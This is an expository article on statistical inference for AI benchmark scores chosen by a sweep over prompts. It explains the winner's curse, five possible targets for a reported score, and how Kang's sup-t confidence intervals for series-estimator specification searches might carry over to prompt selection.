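# Confidence intervals for AI capability scores after a search over prompts and shot counts

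## What the best score from a sweep could be estimating

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answer. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a language model can do, and the scores appear in model launches, on public leaderboards and in safety assessments. A score depends on both the model and the setting used to run it. A setting is one complete choice of the prompt's wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt (the shot count), the tools the model may call, the limit on how much text it may process or produce (the token budget) and the amount of randomness in its sampling.

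A model's score can depend heavily on the setting. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tried thousands of paraphrased instructions on 20 models. Swapping the word "excludes" for "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of one small model by 28 percentage points and raised that of a larger sibling by 46. Developers and evaluators therefore search for a setting that gets a model to show the ability it has, which is called elicitation. A common method is a sweep, in which they score one model under many settings on the same items and report the highest score, often with an ordinary confidence interval around it. The theory behind that interval assumes that the setting was chosen without looking at the scores.

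Economists face a similar problem when they approximate an unknown curve by a sum of simple functions. They must decide how many functions to use, and they usually decide after looking at several fits. Byunghoon Kang has worked out confidence intervals that remain valid after such a search. Whether they would also work for a sweep over prompts and shot counts depends on several conditions, but the first question is what quantity the interval should contain. The best score from a sweep could be an estimate of at least five different quantities.

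### A score and its interval

A model that gets 350 of a benchmark's 500 items right has a mean score of 70%, where an item is one question or task with its scoring rule. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the items as random draws from a large, unseen population of similar items. A setting's population score is the average score it would get over that whole population. The 70% is an estimate of the population score, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from it. For items scored right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of items and p is the proportion correct. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 66.0% to 74.0%.

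The 95% is a property of the method. If someone repeatedly drew 500 new items, ran the same setting on them and computed an interval, the coverage would be the share of those intervals that contained the population score. Coverage will be close to 95% if the items are independent draws (related items call for a larger, clustered standard error) and the setting stays the same throughout.

A narrower claim, about only these 500 items, is also possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that repeated runs can estimate the benchmark's own mean as precisely as anyone likes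 and still leave the uncertainty about unseen tasks. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the highest score in a sweep is a fact about those 500 items, and searching does not inflate it. The score becomes inflated when someone uses it to estimate accuracy on other items, which is nearly always the reason for running the benchmark.

### Shots, attempts and the best of k

In the standard error, n is the number of items. Developers also use "samples" to mean worked examples in the prompt or attempts at each item, but neither of those numbers is n.

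Going from no worked examples to five creates a new setting with its own population score. The model may do better or worse, but the estimate is still based on 500 items, so it is about as uncertain as before.

Running every item several times and averaging the results does reduce the uncertainty, up to a limit. Following Miller, write the variance of the mean score, with r attempts at each item, as

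(V_between + V_within/r)/n.

V_between is the variance of success rates across items, which differ in difficulty. V_within is the average variance between attempts at the same item, and extra attempts reduce only its contribution to the variance of the score. In Miller's worked case, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. Two attempts per item then cut the score's variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With any number of attempts, the score still estimates the population score of that setting.

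Counting an item as solved when any one of k attempts succeeds changes the quantity being estimated. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success on a single attempt, written pass@1, is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds, pass@5, averages 0.75 × (1 − 0.8⁵) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵), or about 75%. The chance that all five succeed is about 8%. All three figures describe the same agent in the same setting, so a developer who moves from 35% to 75% by scoring the best of five has not found a better prompt. If a sweep allows retries in some settings but not in others, there is no common scale for choosing the best setting.

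### Five targets

Suppose a developer tries three prompts on 500 items. Prompt A is the benchmark's standard wording, and B and C are the developer's own. Their population scores, which would be unknown in practice, are 68%, 72% and 71%. On the 500 items, A scores 67%, B 71% and C 74%. C has the highest observed score, so the developer reports 74%. Suppose also that a prompt nobody has written, used with a larger token budget, would reach 78%.

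| Target | Value here | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Population score of a setting fixed in advance (A) | 68% | A benchmark compiler who runs every model under one published prompt |
| Population score of the winner (C) | 71% | A user about to put that prompt to work |
| Highest population score among the settings tried (B) | 72% | An evaluator asking whether any tested setting passes a limit |
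| Highest population score over all possible settings | 78% | A safety evaluator worried about people who will keep searching |
| Average result of rerunning the whole search | 71.5% | A firm that retunes its prompts for every new model, or a compiler who lets each entrant tune |

The 71.5% is the average population score of whichever prompt comes top when the developer repeats the exercise many times, with 500 new items each time. If the three prompts' errors are independent, with standard errors of about 2 points, B comes top in about 61% of the repetitions, C in 35% and A in 4%. The average is then 0.61 × 72 + 0.35 × 71 + 0.04 × 68, which is 71.5%.

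So the reported 74% is 3 points too high for the user and 4 points too low for the safety evaluator, even though nothing went wrong in the scoring. A confidence interval around 74% could be good for one of them and useless to the other. An interval can only be right or wrong if the quantity it estimates is stated.

The winner's own population score and the best population score tried are the easiest pair to confuse, since they coincide whenever the search picks the right prompt. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate them for business experiments, where a firm tests several versions of something and adopts the one that did best. The selective winner's curse is the observed score minus the winner's true mean, here 74 − 71 = 3. The global winner's curse is the observed score minus the true mean of the best option, 74 − 72 = 2. The regret is what the firm loses by adopting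 the wrong option, 72 − 71 = 1, and it always equals the selective curse minus the global curse. A correction of exactly 3 points is therefore right for the user but 1 point too large for anyone who wants the best score among the tested settings. In their simulations, no single method did best for every purpose. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, also treat the winner's mean and the value of the population winner as separate problems. They note that a set of intervals with simultaneous coverage, meaning that all of them contain their targets at once with the stated probability, can serve for both, so a method like Kang's is worth trying on a sweep. It doesn't help with the 78%, because its intervals cover only the settings that were tested.

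In their work on prompt sensitivity, Mizrahi and colleagues argued that a developer building one application should look at a model's maximum score over prompts, because the application will use a single fixed prompt, while the maker of a general model should report the average over paraphrases. An average over all the paraphrases avoids the problem described below because it doesn't involve choosing a prompt. For the maximum, they advised checking the chosen prompt on new samples.

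The average result of rerunning the search is the least familiar of the five. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. A tuner with budget B takes a development sample D, searches, and returns a setting. The target is the expected score of the returned setting on a new item, averaged over the item, the tuner's randomness and D. This average is a property of the search procedure, so it need not equal the population score of any particular prompt, just as none of A, B and C has a population score of 71.5%.

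Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also show how easily a difference between targets can be mistaken for an error. They compared several ways of reporting a tuned score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When random search had produced the prompts, the winner's score was on average 3.06 points above their reference value. That reference is the expected score of a softer rule, which spreads its choice over the shortlisted prompts with weights that rise exponentially with the score. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and the rule's temperature is 1, so a prompt at 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of a prompt at 30%, and the reference must be close to the plain average of the shortlist. A good part of the 3 points may therefore be the real advantage of the best prompt over the average one. Zhang and colleagues say that the figure can mix estimation error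 with differences between reporting rules.

### Twenty prompts that are all equally good

The winner's curse is the tendency of the winner's observed score to exceed its population score. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain it for researchers who use hand-labelled texts to choose among prompts. Even prompts with identical true performance will get slightly different scores on any finite set of texts, and picking the highest score favours the prompt that happened to suit that set. Fang and colleagues stress that selecting among prompts causes this bias, even when no training changes the model's parameters.

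It is easiest to see how much luck raises the reported score when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose a sweep tests 20 prompts on 500 items, and each prompt has a population score of exactly 70%, so its measured score has a standard error of 2.05 points. The setting fixed in advance, the winner, the best prompt tried and the rerun search then all have a true value of 70%, so any excess in the reported score is luck.

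Start with independent errors, as if each prompt had been scored on its own 500 items. Each observed score is then 70 plus 2.05 times a draw from the standard normal distribution, to a good approximation, and the winner's score contains the largest of 20 such draws. The largest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87. So the winner's score averages

70 + 1.87 × 2.05 = 73.8%,

an inflation of 3.8 points from a sweep in which no prompt was better than any other. The figure grows slowly with the length of the search: three equal prompts would give 1.7 points, fifty would give 4.6 and a hundred 5.1. In a controlled study, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the best candidate's score on the same data grew more optimistic as the search took in more candidates.

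Now put the ordinary interval around the winner. It extends 1.96 × 2.05 = 4.0 points each way, so it contains the true 70% only if the winner's score is no higher than 74.0%. For that, every one of the 20 prompts must have an error below 1.96 standard errors. Any single prompt manages this with probability 0.975, and all 20 manage it with probability

0.975²⁰ = 0.603.

The interval's coverage is about 60%, not the nominal 95%. The interval could also miss by lying too low, but only if all 20 errors fell below −1.96 at once, which practically never happens. If a developer computes the standard error from the winner's inflated score, it comes out slightly smaller, and coverage falls by a few more percentage points.

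Real sweeps use the same items for every prompt, which reduces the inflation. A hard item tends to be hard however the prompt is worded, so a lucky set of items raises all the scores together and has little effect on which prompt scores highest. Suppose the correlation between any two prompts' errors is 0.8. Then 80% of each error's variance comes from a part shared by all 20 prompts, and 20% from a part specific to that prompt. Only the specific part affects which prompt is chosen. Its standard deviation is √0.2 × 2.05 = 0.92 points, so the inflation becomes 1.87 × 0.92 = 1.7 points.

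In units of the standard error, the winner's total error is the common part plus the largest of the 20 peculiar parts. Its mean is √0.2 × 1.87 = 0.84. The largest of 20 standard normal draws has a variance of 0.28, so the total error has a variance of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The interval covers its target when the total error is below 1.96, which is (1.96 − 0.84)/0.92, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the mean. Coverage is therefore about 89%.

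| 20 equal prompts, 500 items | Average inflation | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3.8 points | 60% |
| Correlation 0.8 | 1.7 points | 89% |

The actual correlation has to be measured, and 0.8 may be too high. Two prompts that both score 70%, with a correlation of 0.8 between their item scores, disagree on 2 × 0.21 × 0.2 = 8.4% of the items, or 42 out of 500. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports counts of such disagreements between prompts before and after automatic optimisation. On a legal benchmark of about 48 test items, the number of correct answers changed by one, while 13 to 17 individual outcomes flipped, or 27–35% of the test set. In the running example, that rate of disagreement would imply a correlation of 0.17 to 0.36, inflation of 3.1 to 3.5 points and coverage of 67% to 74%. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small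 benchmark and an optimiser may change a prompt more than a paraphrase does. Anyone with the item-by-item results of a sweep can estimate the correlation by counting the flips.

The ordinary interval is least reliable when the prompts are equally good. When one setting is far ahead, it wins nearly every time, so luck hardly affects the choice and the interval is nearly right. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated ordinary 90% intervals with independent candidates. The interval contained the winner's true mean in 88.8% of datasets when the signal was strong, 77.9% when it was medium, and 0.85% when there was none. (By the same arithmetic as above, with 0.95 in place of 0.975, coverage that low corresponds to roughly 90 to 100 equal candidates.) In another of their simulations, one candidate was truly better than the rest by four standard errors.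 Overall coverage was 85.2%, but when a wrong candidate came top, the interval never contained that candidate's true mean, because an inferior candidate could win only with a very large error.

Published sweeps mostly lie between the extremes. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tests six models under five prompting methods, two of which search for good worked examples, and gives every score an ordinary 95% interval. Its summary table includes a row for the highest score minus the baseline. The two searching methods never saw the test items, so their searches don't inflate the scores, but choosing the highest of the five methods used the test scores. On GPQA, a set of 446 graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 Mini scored 57.6% under the baseline and 66.6%, 66.4%, 65.5% and 68.4% under the others, with intervals of 4.3 to 4.7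 points each way. The rise of about ten points over the baseline is too large for selection to explain, but selection could explain at least part of the lead of 68.4% over the other three. If those four methods were truly equal, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average with independent errors and about 1 point too high with a correlation of 0.8. The paper then compares the 68.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score, 64.1%, and reports that the gap between the two models widened from 0.6 to 4.3 points. Both scores were selected as the highest for their model, so some of the inflation should cancel in the difference, but neither score's printed interval accounts for the selection.

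The same thing happens on leaderboards, where the candidates are models instead of prompts. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models. Two models shared first place with 79.2%. By resampling the tasks and reranking the models each time, Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score was about 0.9 points too high, roughly half a standard error. That is well below the 3.8 points in the equal-prompt example, as expected when most of the models are not close to the lead and all of them face the same tasks. But it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025.

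## How one interval can hold for every number of series terms

Kang (2020), in *Inference in Nonparametric Series Estimation with Specification Searches*, replaces the ordinary interval's 1.96 with a larger number computed from the data, so that the intervals for regressions with different numbers of terms all hold at once. An economist can then pick any of these regressions, for any reason, without its interval losing coverage. The chosen regression must still have enough terms to follow the true curve closely, and this condition accounts for most of the difficulty.

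### Fitting a curve with K terms

Suppose an economist has data on n people and wants to know how hours of work depend on the wage. Write y for a person's hours and x for the wage. The model is

y = g0(x) + ε,

where g0(x) is the average number of hours among people with wage x, and ε is a person's departure from that average. Nobody knows the shape of g0. A series estimator approximates it by a weighted sum of K simple functions,

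β1·p1(x) + β2·p2(x) + … + βK·pK(x).

The functions might be powers of x (1, x, x² and so on) or splines, which are pieces of polynomials joined at points called knots. Least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The height of the fitted curve at wage x, written ĝ(K, x), estimates g0(x).

This estimate can be wrong for two reasons. First, a sum of K functions may be unable to match the true curve even with unlimited data. The gap at x between the true curve and the best K-term fit is the approximation error, r(K, x), which generally shrinks as K grows. Second, the weights are estimates, and each extra weight adds noise. If the errors ε all have variance σ², the variance of the fitted values, averaged over the data points, is σ²K/n. *Some New Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Series* (2012) shows that the standard error at a single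 point typically grows like √K.

For example, suppose the true curve is x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, an error variance of 1, and 200 observations. The target is the curve's height at x = 0.5, which is 0.25. The best straight line (K = 2) is x − 1/6. Its height at that point is 0.333, which is 0.083 too high no matter how large the sample is. The estimated height has a standard error of about 0.071. Adding the term x² (K = 3) removes the approximation error but raises the standard error to about 0.106.

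### Why 1.96 stops working when the data choose K

If the economist chooses K, the number of series terms, before seeing the fits, and the approximation error is negligible, the t-statistic (the estimate minus the truth, divided by the standard error) is approximately standard normal, and the ordinary interval keeps its 95% coverage. Choosing K after seeing the fits can make that coverage inaccurate through selection and bias.

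Selection causes the same kind of problem here as with the twenty equal prompts. Suppose the true curve is flat at zero, so neither the line nor the quadratic has any approximation error, and the economist reports whichever fit looks more significant. For the two fits in the example, the reported interval then contains zero with probability about 91.5%. A less self-serving rule reduces coverage less, but in general nobody knows the distribution of the t-statistic at a chosen K.

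Bias can be worse. A common way to choose K is cross-validation, which fits the curve on part of the data, predicts the rest, and keeps the K that predicts best. Good prediction calls for a compromise between approximation error and noise, and at the best compromise the two are of similar size. That is fine for prediction and bad for a confidence interval, which allows only for noise. Kang (2017), in *Inference in Nonparametric Series Estimation with Data-Dependent Undersmoothing*, gives the error rate of an interval that extends c standard errors each way when the bias is ν standard errors:

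F(c, ν) = 1 − Φ(c − ν) + Φ(−c − ν),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With c = 1.96 the error rate is 5% when there is no bias, 17% when the bias equals one standard error, and 52% when it equals two. The straight line in the example has a bias of 0.083/0.071, or about 1.2 standard errors, so its ordinary interval contains the true height only 78% of the time.

Collecting more data does not shrink the bias relative to the standard error if K grows too slowly. Suppose the approximation bias shrinks like 1/K², a typical rate for a curve with two derivatives. The standard error behaves like √(K/n), so the ratio of bias to standard error behaves like √n/K^2.5. The K that predicts best grows like n^(1/5), and at that rate the ratio stays constant. If K grows like n^(1/3) instead, the ratio shrinks like n^(−1/3) and the bias eventually becomes negligible.

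Undersmoothing means using enough terms that the approximation error is negligible compared with the standard error. This widens the interval, and econometricians have only rules of thumb for how many terms to add. One is to add a few terms to the number that cross-validation picks. Another is to keep adding terms until the standard error is large relative to further changes in the estimate. Both rules involve looking at several fits, so an economist who undersmooths to avoid bias still faces the selection problem.

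### The largest t-statistic

Kang's construction deals with selection and leaves undersmoothing as an assumption. It has five steps.

1. Fit the regression for every K in the candidate set, and record each estimate ĝ(K, x) and its standard error SE(K). The t-statistic for each K is T(K) = (ĝ(K, x) − g0(x))/SE(K). Nobody can compute it, because g0(x) is unknown, but the method needs only its distribution.

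2. Split each t-statistic into noise and bias: T(K) = t(K) − r(K, x)/SE(K), plus a remainder that vanishes in large samples. The noise term t(K) is a weighted sum of the errors ε of all n observations, with weights that depend on K.

3. Estimate the correlation between the noise terms for every pair of Ks. They are correlated because every fit uses the same errors. Kang's general formula works from the residuals of the two fits and allows the noise to vary with x. If the error variance is constant and the larger fit contains all the terms of the smaller, the correlation is simply the smaller standard error divided by the larger. In the example it is 0.071/0.106, or two thirds.

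4. Simulate a vector (Z_1, …, Z_p) of normal variables, one for each of the p candidates, with mean 0, variance 1 and the estimated correlations. Record the largest absolute entry, max over j of |Z_j|. Do this 1,000 or 5,000 times. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below is the sup-t critical value, c.

5. Give every K the interval ĝ(K, x) ± c·SE(K).

For the line and the quadratic, c comes to about 2.19. With one candidate it would be 1.96, and with two independent candidates 2.24.

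The method works for any selection rule because the absolute t-statistic at the chosen K cannot exceed the largest absolute t-statistic in the set. If approximation error is negligible, the largest stays below c with a probability of about 95%, and whenever it does, every interval contains g0(x), including the one the economist reports. Coverage is therefore at least about 95% whether the economist chose K by cross-validation, out of habit or by deliberately hunting for the most striking result. If the selection rule doesn't favor extreme t-statistics, the interval is wider than necessary.

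Kang also extends the construction to a band meant to contain the whole curve. The maximum then runs over all values of x as well as all K, and the correlations become awkward to write down, so a bootstrap replaces the simulated normal vectors. It gives every observation a random weight, refits all the regressions, and records the largest gap between the reweighted and original fits, measured in standard errors. (For kernel regression, which averages nearby observations, Armstrong and Kolesár had made a similar adjustment for searches over the width of the neighbourhood.)

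### Why the normal approximation holds for a long list

With a fixed, finite list of candidates, a central limit theorem can be enough, because the t-statistics become jointly normal as n grows. Kang also allows the list to grow with the sample, so that larger datasets can support a wider search. The vector of t-statistics then keeps gaining entries, and in general its maximum has no limiting distribution.

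The proof instead constructs, for each sample size, a normal vector with the same correlations as the noise terms. With high probability, the vector's largest absolute entry is very close to that of the noise terms. An earlier inequality by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato makes this possible. Its error bound depends on the number of candidates only through logarithms, so a long list of candidates does little harm to the approximation.

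Coverage could still be wrong if the maximum had a good chance of falling almost exactly at c, because even a tiny discrepancy could then move many samples from one side of c to the other. A second inequality, which Kang states in the paper's *Online Supplementary Material* (2020), rules this out. If a is the average value of the maximum of p standard normal variables, however correlated, then the probability that the maximum lands within ε of any given number is at most 4ε(a + 1). The value of a is never more than √(2 log p), which is about 2.1 for ten candidates and 3.7 for a thousand. The discrepancy between the t-statistics and the normal vector therefore only has to shrink faster than 1/√(log p). Part of that discrepancy comes from bias, so the theorem requires the ratio of approximation error to standard error to shrink that fast too.

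### What the theorem assumes and what it guarantees

Kang's main result for a single point x, Theorem 3.1, rests on these premises:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution. (Li and Liao (2018), in *Uniform Nonparametric Series Inference for Dependent Data*, and *Simultaneous Inference for Nonlinear Time Series, a Sieve M-regression Approach* (2026) construct confidence bands for series estimators when observations depend on one another over time.)
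- The candidate set does not depend on the data. Kang suggests that cross-validation could help to decide where the set should start, but leaves the theory of such a set to later work.
- The family of basis functions stays the same throughout. The economist may search over the number of knots, for example, but not over the order of the splines as well.
- The errors have some variance at every x, and their tails are not too heavy. A bounded fourth moment is enough.
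- The largest K is small relative to the sample. For splines, if the errors have only four bounded moments, K must grow more slowly than √n, up to logarithmic factors. With thinner tails it need only grow more slowly than n, again up to logarithms.
- The estimated variances and correlations converge to the true ones fast enough.
- The approximation error is negligible beside the standard error, either at every K or at the chosen one.

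The theorem's guarantee has two versions, depending on where undersmoothing holds. A remark after the theorem describes a third version for when undersmoothing fails.

| Intervals | What they contain | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| All K at once | g0(x) in every interval, with probability approaching 95% | Negligible at every K in the set |
| The chosen K only | g0(x), with probability at least 95% in large samples | Negligible at the chosen K |
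| All K at once | The height at x of each K's own best fit, with probability approaching 95% | May be large beside the standard error |

In the example, the first guarantee is unavailable because the line has too much bias. Even with the multiplier of 2.19, the line's interval contains the true height of 0.25 only about 84% of the time. The second guarantee applies if the economist's rule ends at the quadratic. The third holds for both fits. With about 95% probability, the line's interval contains 0.333 and the quadratic's contains 0.25. Both intervals are then correct, but they estimate different quantities, and only the quadratic's estimates the height of the true curve.

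The second guarantee is the most useful in practice. Its proof compares only the noise terms across the candidate set and then adds the bias of the chosen K, so the other candidates' bias doesn't matter. The set can therefore include small Ks that fit badly, as most real searches do, provided the final choice isn't one of them. This gives a formal basis for starting from cross-validation and adding terms, but not for deciding how many to add. The number needed depends on the unknown curve, and the sup-t critical value doesn't help determine it because the simulation in step 4 leaves bias out. A larger multiplier does offset a little bias. When the bias equals one standard error, raising c from 1.96 to 2.5 increases coverage at a single K from 83% to 93%, but when the bias equals two standard errors, coverage at c = 2.5 is still only 69%.

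Kang's 2017 working paper mainly covers a different method, for searches in which some candidates have serious bias. It takes the union of all the intervals, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. Even with the usual multiplier of 1.96, the union has at least 95% coverage if the largest K has negligible approximation error, because it contains that candidate's own interval. If every candidate has negligible approximation error, a multiplier below 1.96 is enough. The intersection of the sup-t intervals is much narrower, but it is valid only if every candidate has negligible bias. If the bias at even one K keeps growing relative to its standard error, the intersection's coverage goes to zero.

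### Results with 200 observations

Kang tested the intervals on simulated data from three known curves: one that rises steeply in the middle, a wave that dies away, and a gently sloping line with a narrow peak at x = 0.5. Each of 2,000 replications drew 200 observations, with more noise at some values of x than at others. The fits were quadratic splines with 6 to 12 evenly spaced knots. That range runs from 2n^(1/5), roughly the best rate for prediction, to 2n^(1/3), an undersmoothed rate. Cross-validation chose K in every replication. The table gives coverage, with average interval length in brackets.

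| Curve and point | 1.96, cross-validated K | Sup-t, cross-validated K | Sup-t, two more knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve, x = 0.2 | 93% (0.27) | 98% (0.37) | 98% (0.51) |
| Rising curve, x = 0.5 | 93% (0.36) | 98% (0.46) | 98% (0.49) |
| Wave, x = 0.2 | 80% (0.28) | 93% (0.37) | 98% (0.51) |
| Wave, x = 0.5 | 93% (0.36) | 97% (0.46) | 98% (0.49) |
| Peak, x = 0.2 | 77% (0.29) | 88% (0.39) | 98% (0.52) |
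| Peak, x = 0.5 | 65% (0.40) | 74% (0.50) | 92% (0.53) |

On the rising curve, selection does little harm. The ordinary interval's coverage is only two points short, and the sup-t interval overshoots to 98% because cross-validation doesn't select for extreme t-statistics. In the bottom row, at the top of the peak, the problem is mostly bias. The larger critical value makes the interval a quarter longer but raises coverage by only 9 points. Adding two more knots then raises coverage by another 18 points and lengthens the interval by only 0.03. By the formula for F, a constant bias of about 1.6 standard errors would produce coverage of 65%.

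Coverage did not improve steadily with more data. In the *Online Supplementary Material*, the ordinary interval at the top of the peak had 90% coverage with 100 observations, 65% with 200, and 94% with 500. This may be because the knots move as their number changes, and a spline follows a narrow peak better when the knots happen to fall in the right places. A researcher with a single dataset wouldn't know whether the interval had good coverage.

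The worst result came from replacing the splines with polynomials of order 3 to 6. Coverage at the top of the peak was 0% for the ordinary interval, the sup-t interval and the sup-t interval with two more terms. None of these polynomials can bend sharply enough to reach the peak, so every candidate was wrong in the same way and the search had nothing better to choose. Keeping the family of basis functions fixed is harmless only if the family contains a good approximation at a feasible K.

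The sup-t band with the cross-validated K covered the whole curve 97% of the time for the rising curve and 96% for the wave, but 75% for the curve with the peak. Adding two knots raised coverage for the peaked curve to 97%. In a supplementary test with two predictors, whose values clustered near the edges of their range, coverage of the whole surface was 82%, or 86% with extra knots. So even after undersmoothing with extra knots, coverage can fall well short of 95% with 200 observations.

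### Wages and hours of work in Sweden

Kang's application returns to a study by Blomquist and Newey from 2002 of how wages affect hours of work. The data cover 2,321 married or cohabiting Swedish men aged 20 to 60, surveyed in 1973, 1980 and 1990. Taxes make the relation complicated, because the wage a man keeps from an extra hour depends on how much he already earns. Blomquist and Newey fitted eleven specifications, each adding terms to the one before, and reported the wage elasticity of hours. An elasticity of 0.05 means that a 1% higher wage goes with 0.05% more hours. (The elasticity depends on the slope of the curve, not its height, but the theorem carries over to slopes.)

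Kang computed a critical value of 2.503 from only the standard errors in the published table, using the ratio rule for correlations and 100,000 simulated vectors. The table below gives five of the eleven specifications. The sup-t intervals for the first and last use this critical value as their multiplier.

| Specification | Estimate | Standard error | Ordinary 95% interval | Sup-t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
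| 1st (fewest terms) | 0.0372 | 0.0104 | 0.0168 to 0.0576 | 0.0112 to 0.0632 |
| 5th (cross-validation's choice) | 0.0543 | 0.0151 | 0.0247 to 0.0839 | 0.0165 to 0.0921 |
| 6th | 0.0659 | 0.0197 | 0.0273 to 0.1045 | 0.0166 to 0.1152 |
| 7th | 0.0628 | 0.0223 | 0.0191 to 0.1065 | 0.0070 to 0.1186 |
| 11th (most terms) | 0.0714 | 0.0289 | 0.0148 to 0.1280 | −0.0009 to 0.1437 |

At the specification selected by cross-validation, allowing for the search makes the interval 28% longer. Using a specification two steps larger, as a precaution against bias, makes it nearly 50% longer still. The conclusion that higher wages go with more hours holds at every specification except the largest. The elasticity estimated from a conventional parametric model, 0.123, is above the sup-t intervals at the fifth, sixth and seventh specifications.

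The overlap of the eleven sup-t intervals, 0.0442 to 0.0632, is less than a third as long as the ordinary interval for the specification that cross-validation chose, but it is not safe to report. If approximation error were negligible in all eleven specifications, the true elasticity would lie in every sup-t interval at once, and therefore in the overlap, with 95% probability. However, the overlap's upper end comes entirely from the first specification, which has only a constant and two linear terms and by far the worst cross-validation score of the eleven. That specification's low estimate may well reflect bias.

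The usual alternative to simulation is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the candidates and ignores their correlation. For eleven candidates its multiplier is about 2.84, which makes its intervals 13% longer than Kang's. The intervals for the seventh and tenth specifications would then reach zero, as well as the eleventh's. Kang's sup-t multiplier of 2.503, about what four independent candidates would need, is smaller because several specifications are near duplicates. The seventh and eighth have the same standard error, 0.0223, so by the ratio rule their t-statistics are almost perfectly correlated, while the correlation between the first and the eleventh is only 0.0104/0.0289, or 0.36.

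Because c comes from a simulation, it has some error. The standard error of a critical value near 2.5 is about 0.05 with 1,000 draws and about 0.005 with 100,000. Kang's 2017 working paper gave 2.4764 for the same eleven specifications, and simulation error from a few thousand draws could explain the difference. This difference moves the ends of the interval for the specification that cross-validation chose by 0.0005 or less.

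Kang also considers regressions where the target is a single coefficient, such as the effect of a policy, and the series terms only control for other variables. If there are very few controls relative to the sample size n, the estimates of the coefficient are nearly the same for every K, so the critical value stays close to 1.96 even after a search over K. With constant error variances, the correlation between the t-statistics for K1 and K2 controls, where K1 is the smaller, is √((1 − K2/n)/(1 − K1/n)). Going from 1 control per hundred observations to 5 gives a correlation of 0.98. Going from 10 to 50 gives 0.75, which is low enough that the critical value must be noticeably higher to account for the search.

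## Replacing series terms with prompts

A sweep over prompts has a lot in common with the economist's search. There is a list of candidates, all of them use the same data, and somebody picks one after seeing the results. So it is tempting to put prompts where Kang has numbers of terms and compute the sup-t critical value as before. Whether the guarantee survives depends on its premises. The easiest sweep to check is one with a fixed list, where the developer writes down every prompt in advance and then scores the model under all of them on the same items. (Searches that write new prompts in response to earlier scores break this condition.)

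### Each prompt has its own target

Every regression in Kang's candidate set estimates the same number, the height of one curve at one point. Each prompt's observed score, by contrast, estimates that prompt's own population score. If prompt A has a population score of 68% and prompt B has 72%, A's observed score is an unbiased estimate of 68%, not a biased estimate of 72%.

This rules out both versions of the guarantee in which the intervals contain the true curve. The version for regressions with serious approximation error carries over. In that version, each interval contains the height of that regression's own best fit. For prompts, this means there is a probability of about 95% that every prompt's interval, including the winner's, contains that prompt's own population score.

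Replacing series terms with prompts removes the need for undersmoothing, the condition behind the worst results in Kang's simulations, because an average of item scores has no approximation error. But the resulting interval doesn't measure what the model could do with a better prompt. One could treat the highest score that any prompt would get as the counterpart to the true curve, and a prompt's distance from that score as approximation error. For a smooth curve, theory gives the rate at which approximation error shrinks as K grows, but no such rate is known for adding prompts to a list.

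Economists usually add terms as a precaution, accepting more noise in exchange for less bias. Choosing a prompt involves no such tradeoff, so no prompt on the list is the cautious choice. With 500 items, a prompt that scores 70% has a standard error of 2.05 points and one that scores 80% has 1.79, but the extra noise doesn't come with less bias. The overlap of all the intervals also loses its meaning, because two intervals that don't overlap only suggest that one prompt is better than the other.

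### Prompts resemble families of basis functions

Kang allows a search over the number of terms, K, within one family of functions but not across families, because the bias depends on the family as well as on K. Two prompts are more like two families, such as splines and polynomials, than like splines with six and seven knots, because the prompts have no natural order and neither contains the other.

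That would invalidate the method if the target were a common curve, but the version that carries over needs only the joint distribution of the errors, which exists for any list of averages over the same items. For prompts, the correlations have to be computed from the item-by-item results. Kang's shortcut for the Swedish wage data, dividing the smaller standard error by the larger, doesn't work here. Twenty prompts that all score near 70% have almost identical standard errors, so the shortcut would put every correlation near 1 and the critical value near the unadjusted 1.96.

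### Any way of choosing the winner is allowed

The premise about selection also holds for prompts, because the chosen prompt's absolute t-statistic cannot exceed the largest on the list. The same intervals therefore apply under different selection rules, such as taking the highest-scoring prompt or the cheapest prompt within a point of the highest.

In *Valid post-selection inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) built a general theory on this fact for researchers who choose regression variables after looking at the data. Their intervals hold for every selection procedure, even when the chosen regression is wrong, because the target is the coefficient within that regression. The target therefore changes with the variables chosen, just as it changes with the prompt chosen. Berk and colleagues also point out that, because the intervals cover every selection procedure, they are generally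 wider than any particular one needs.

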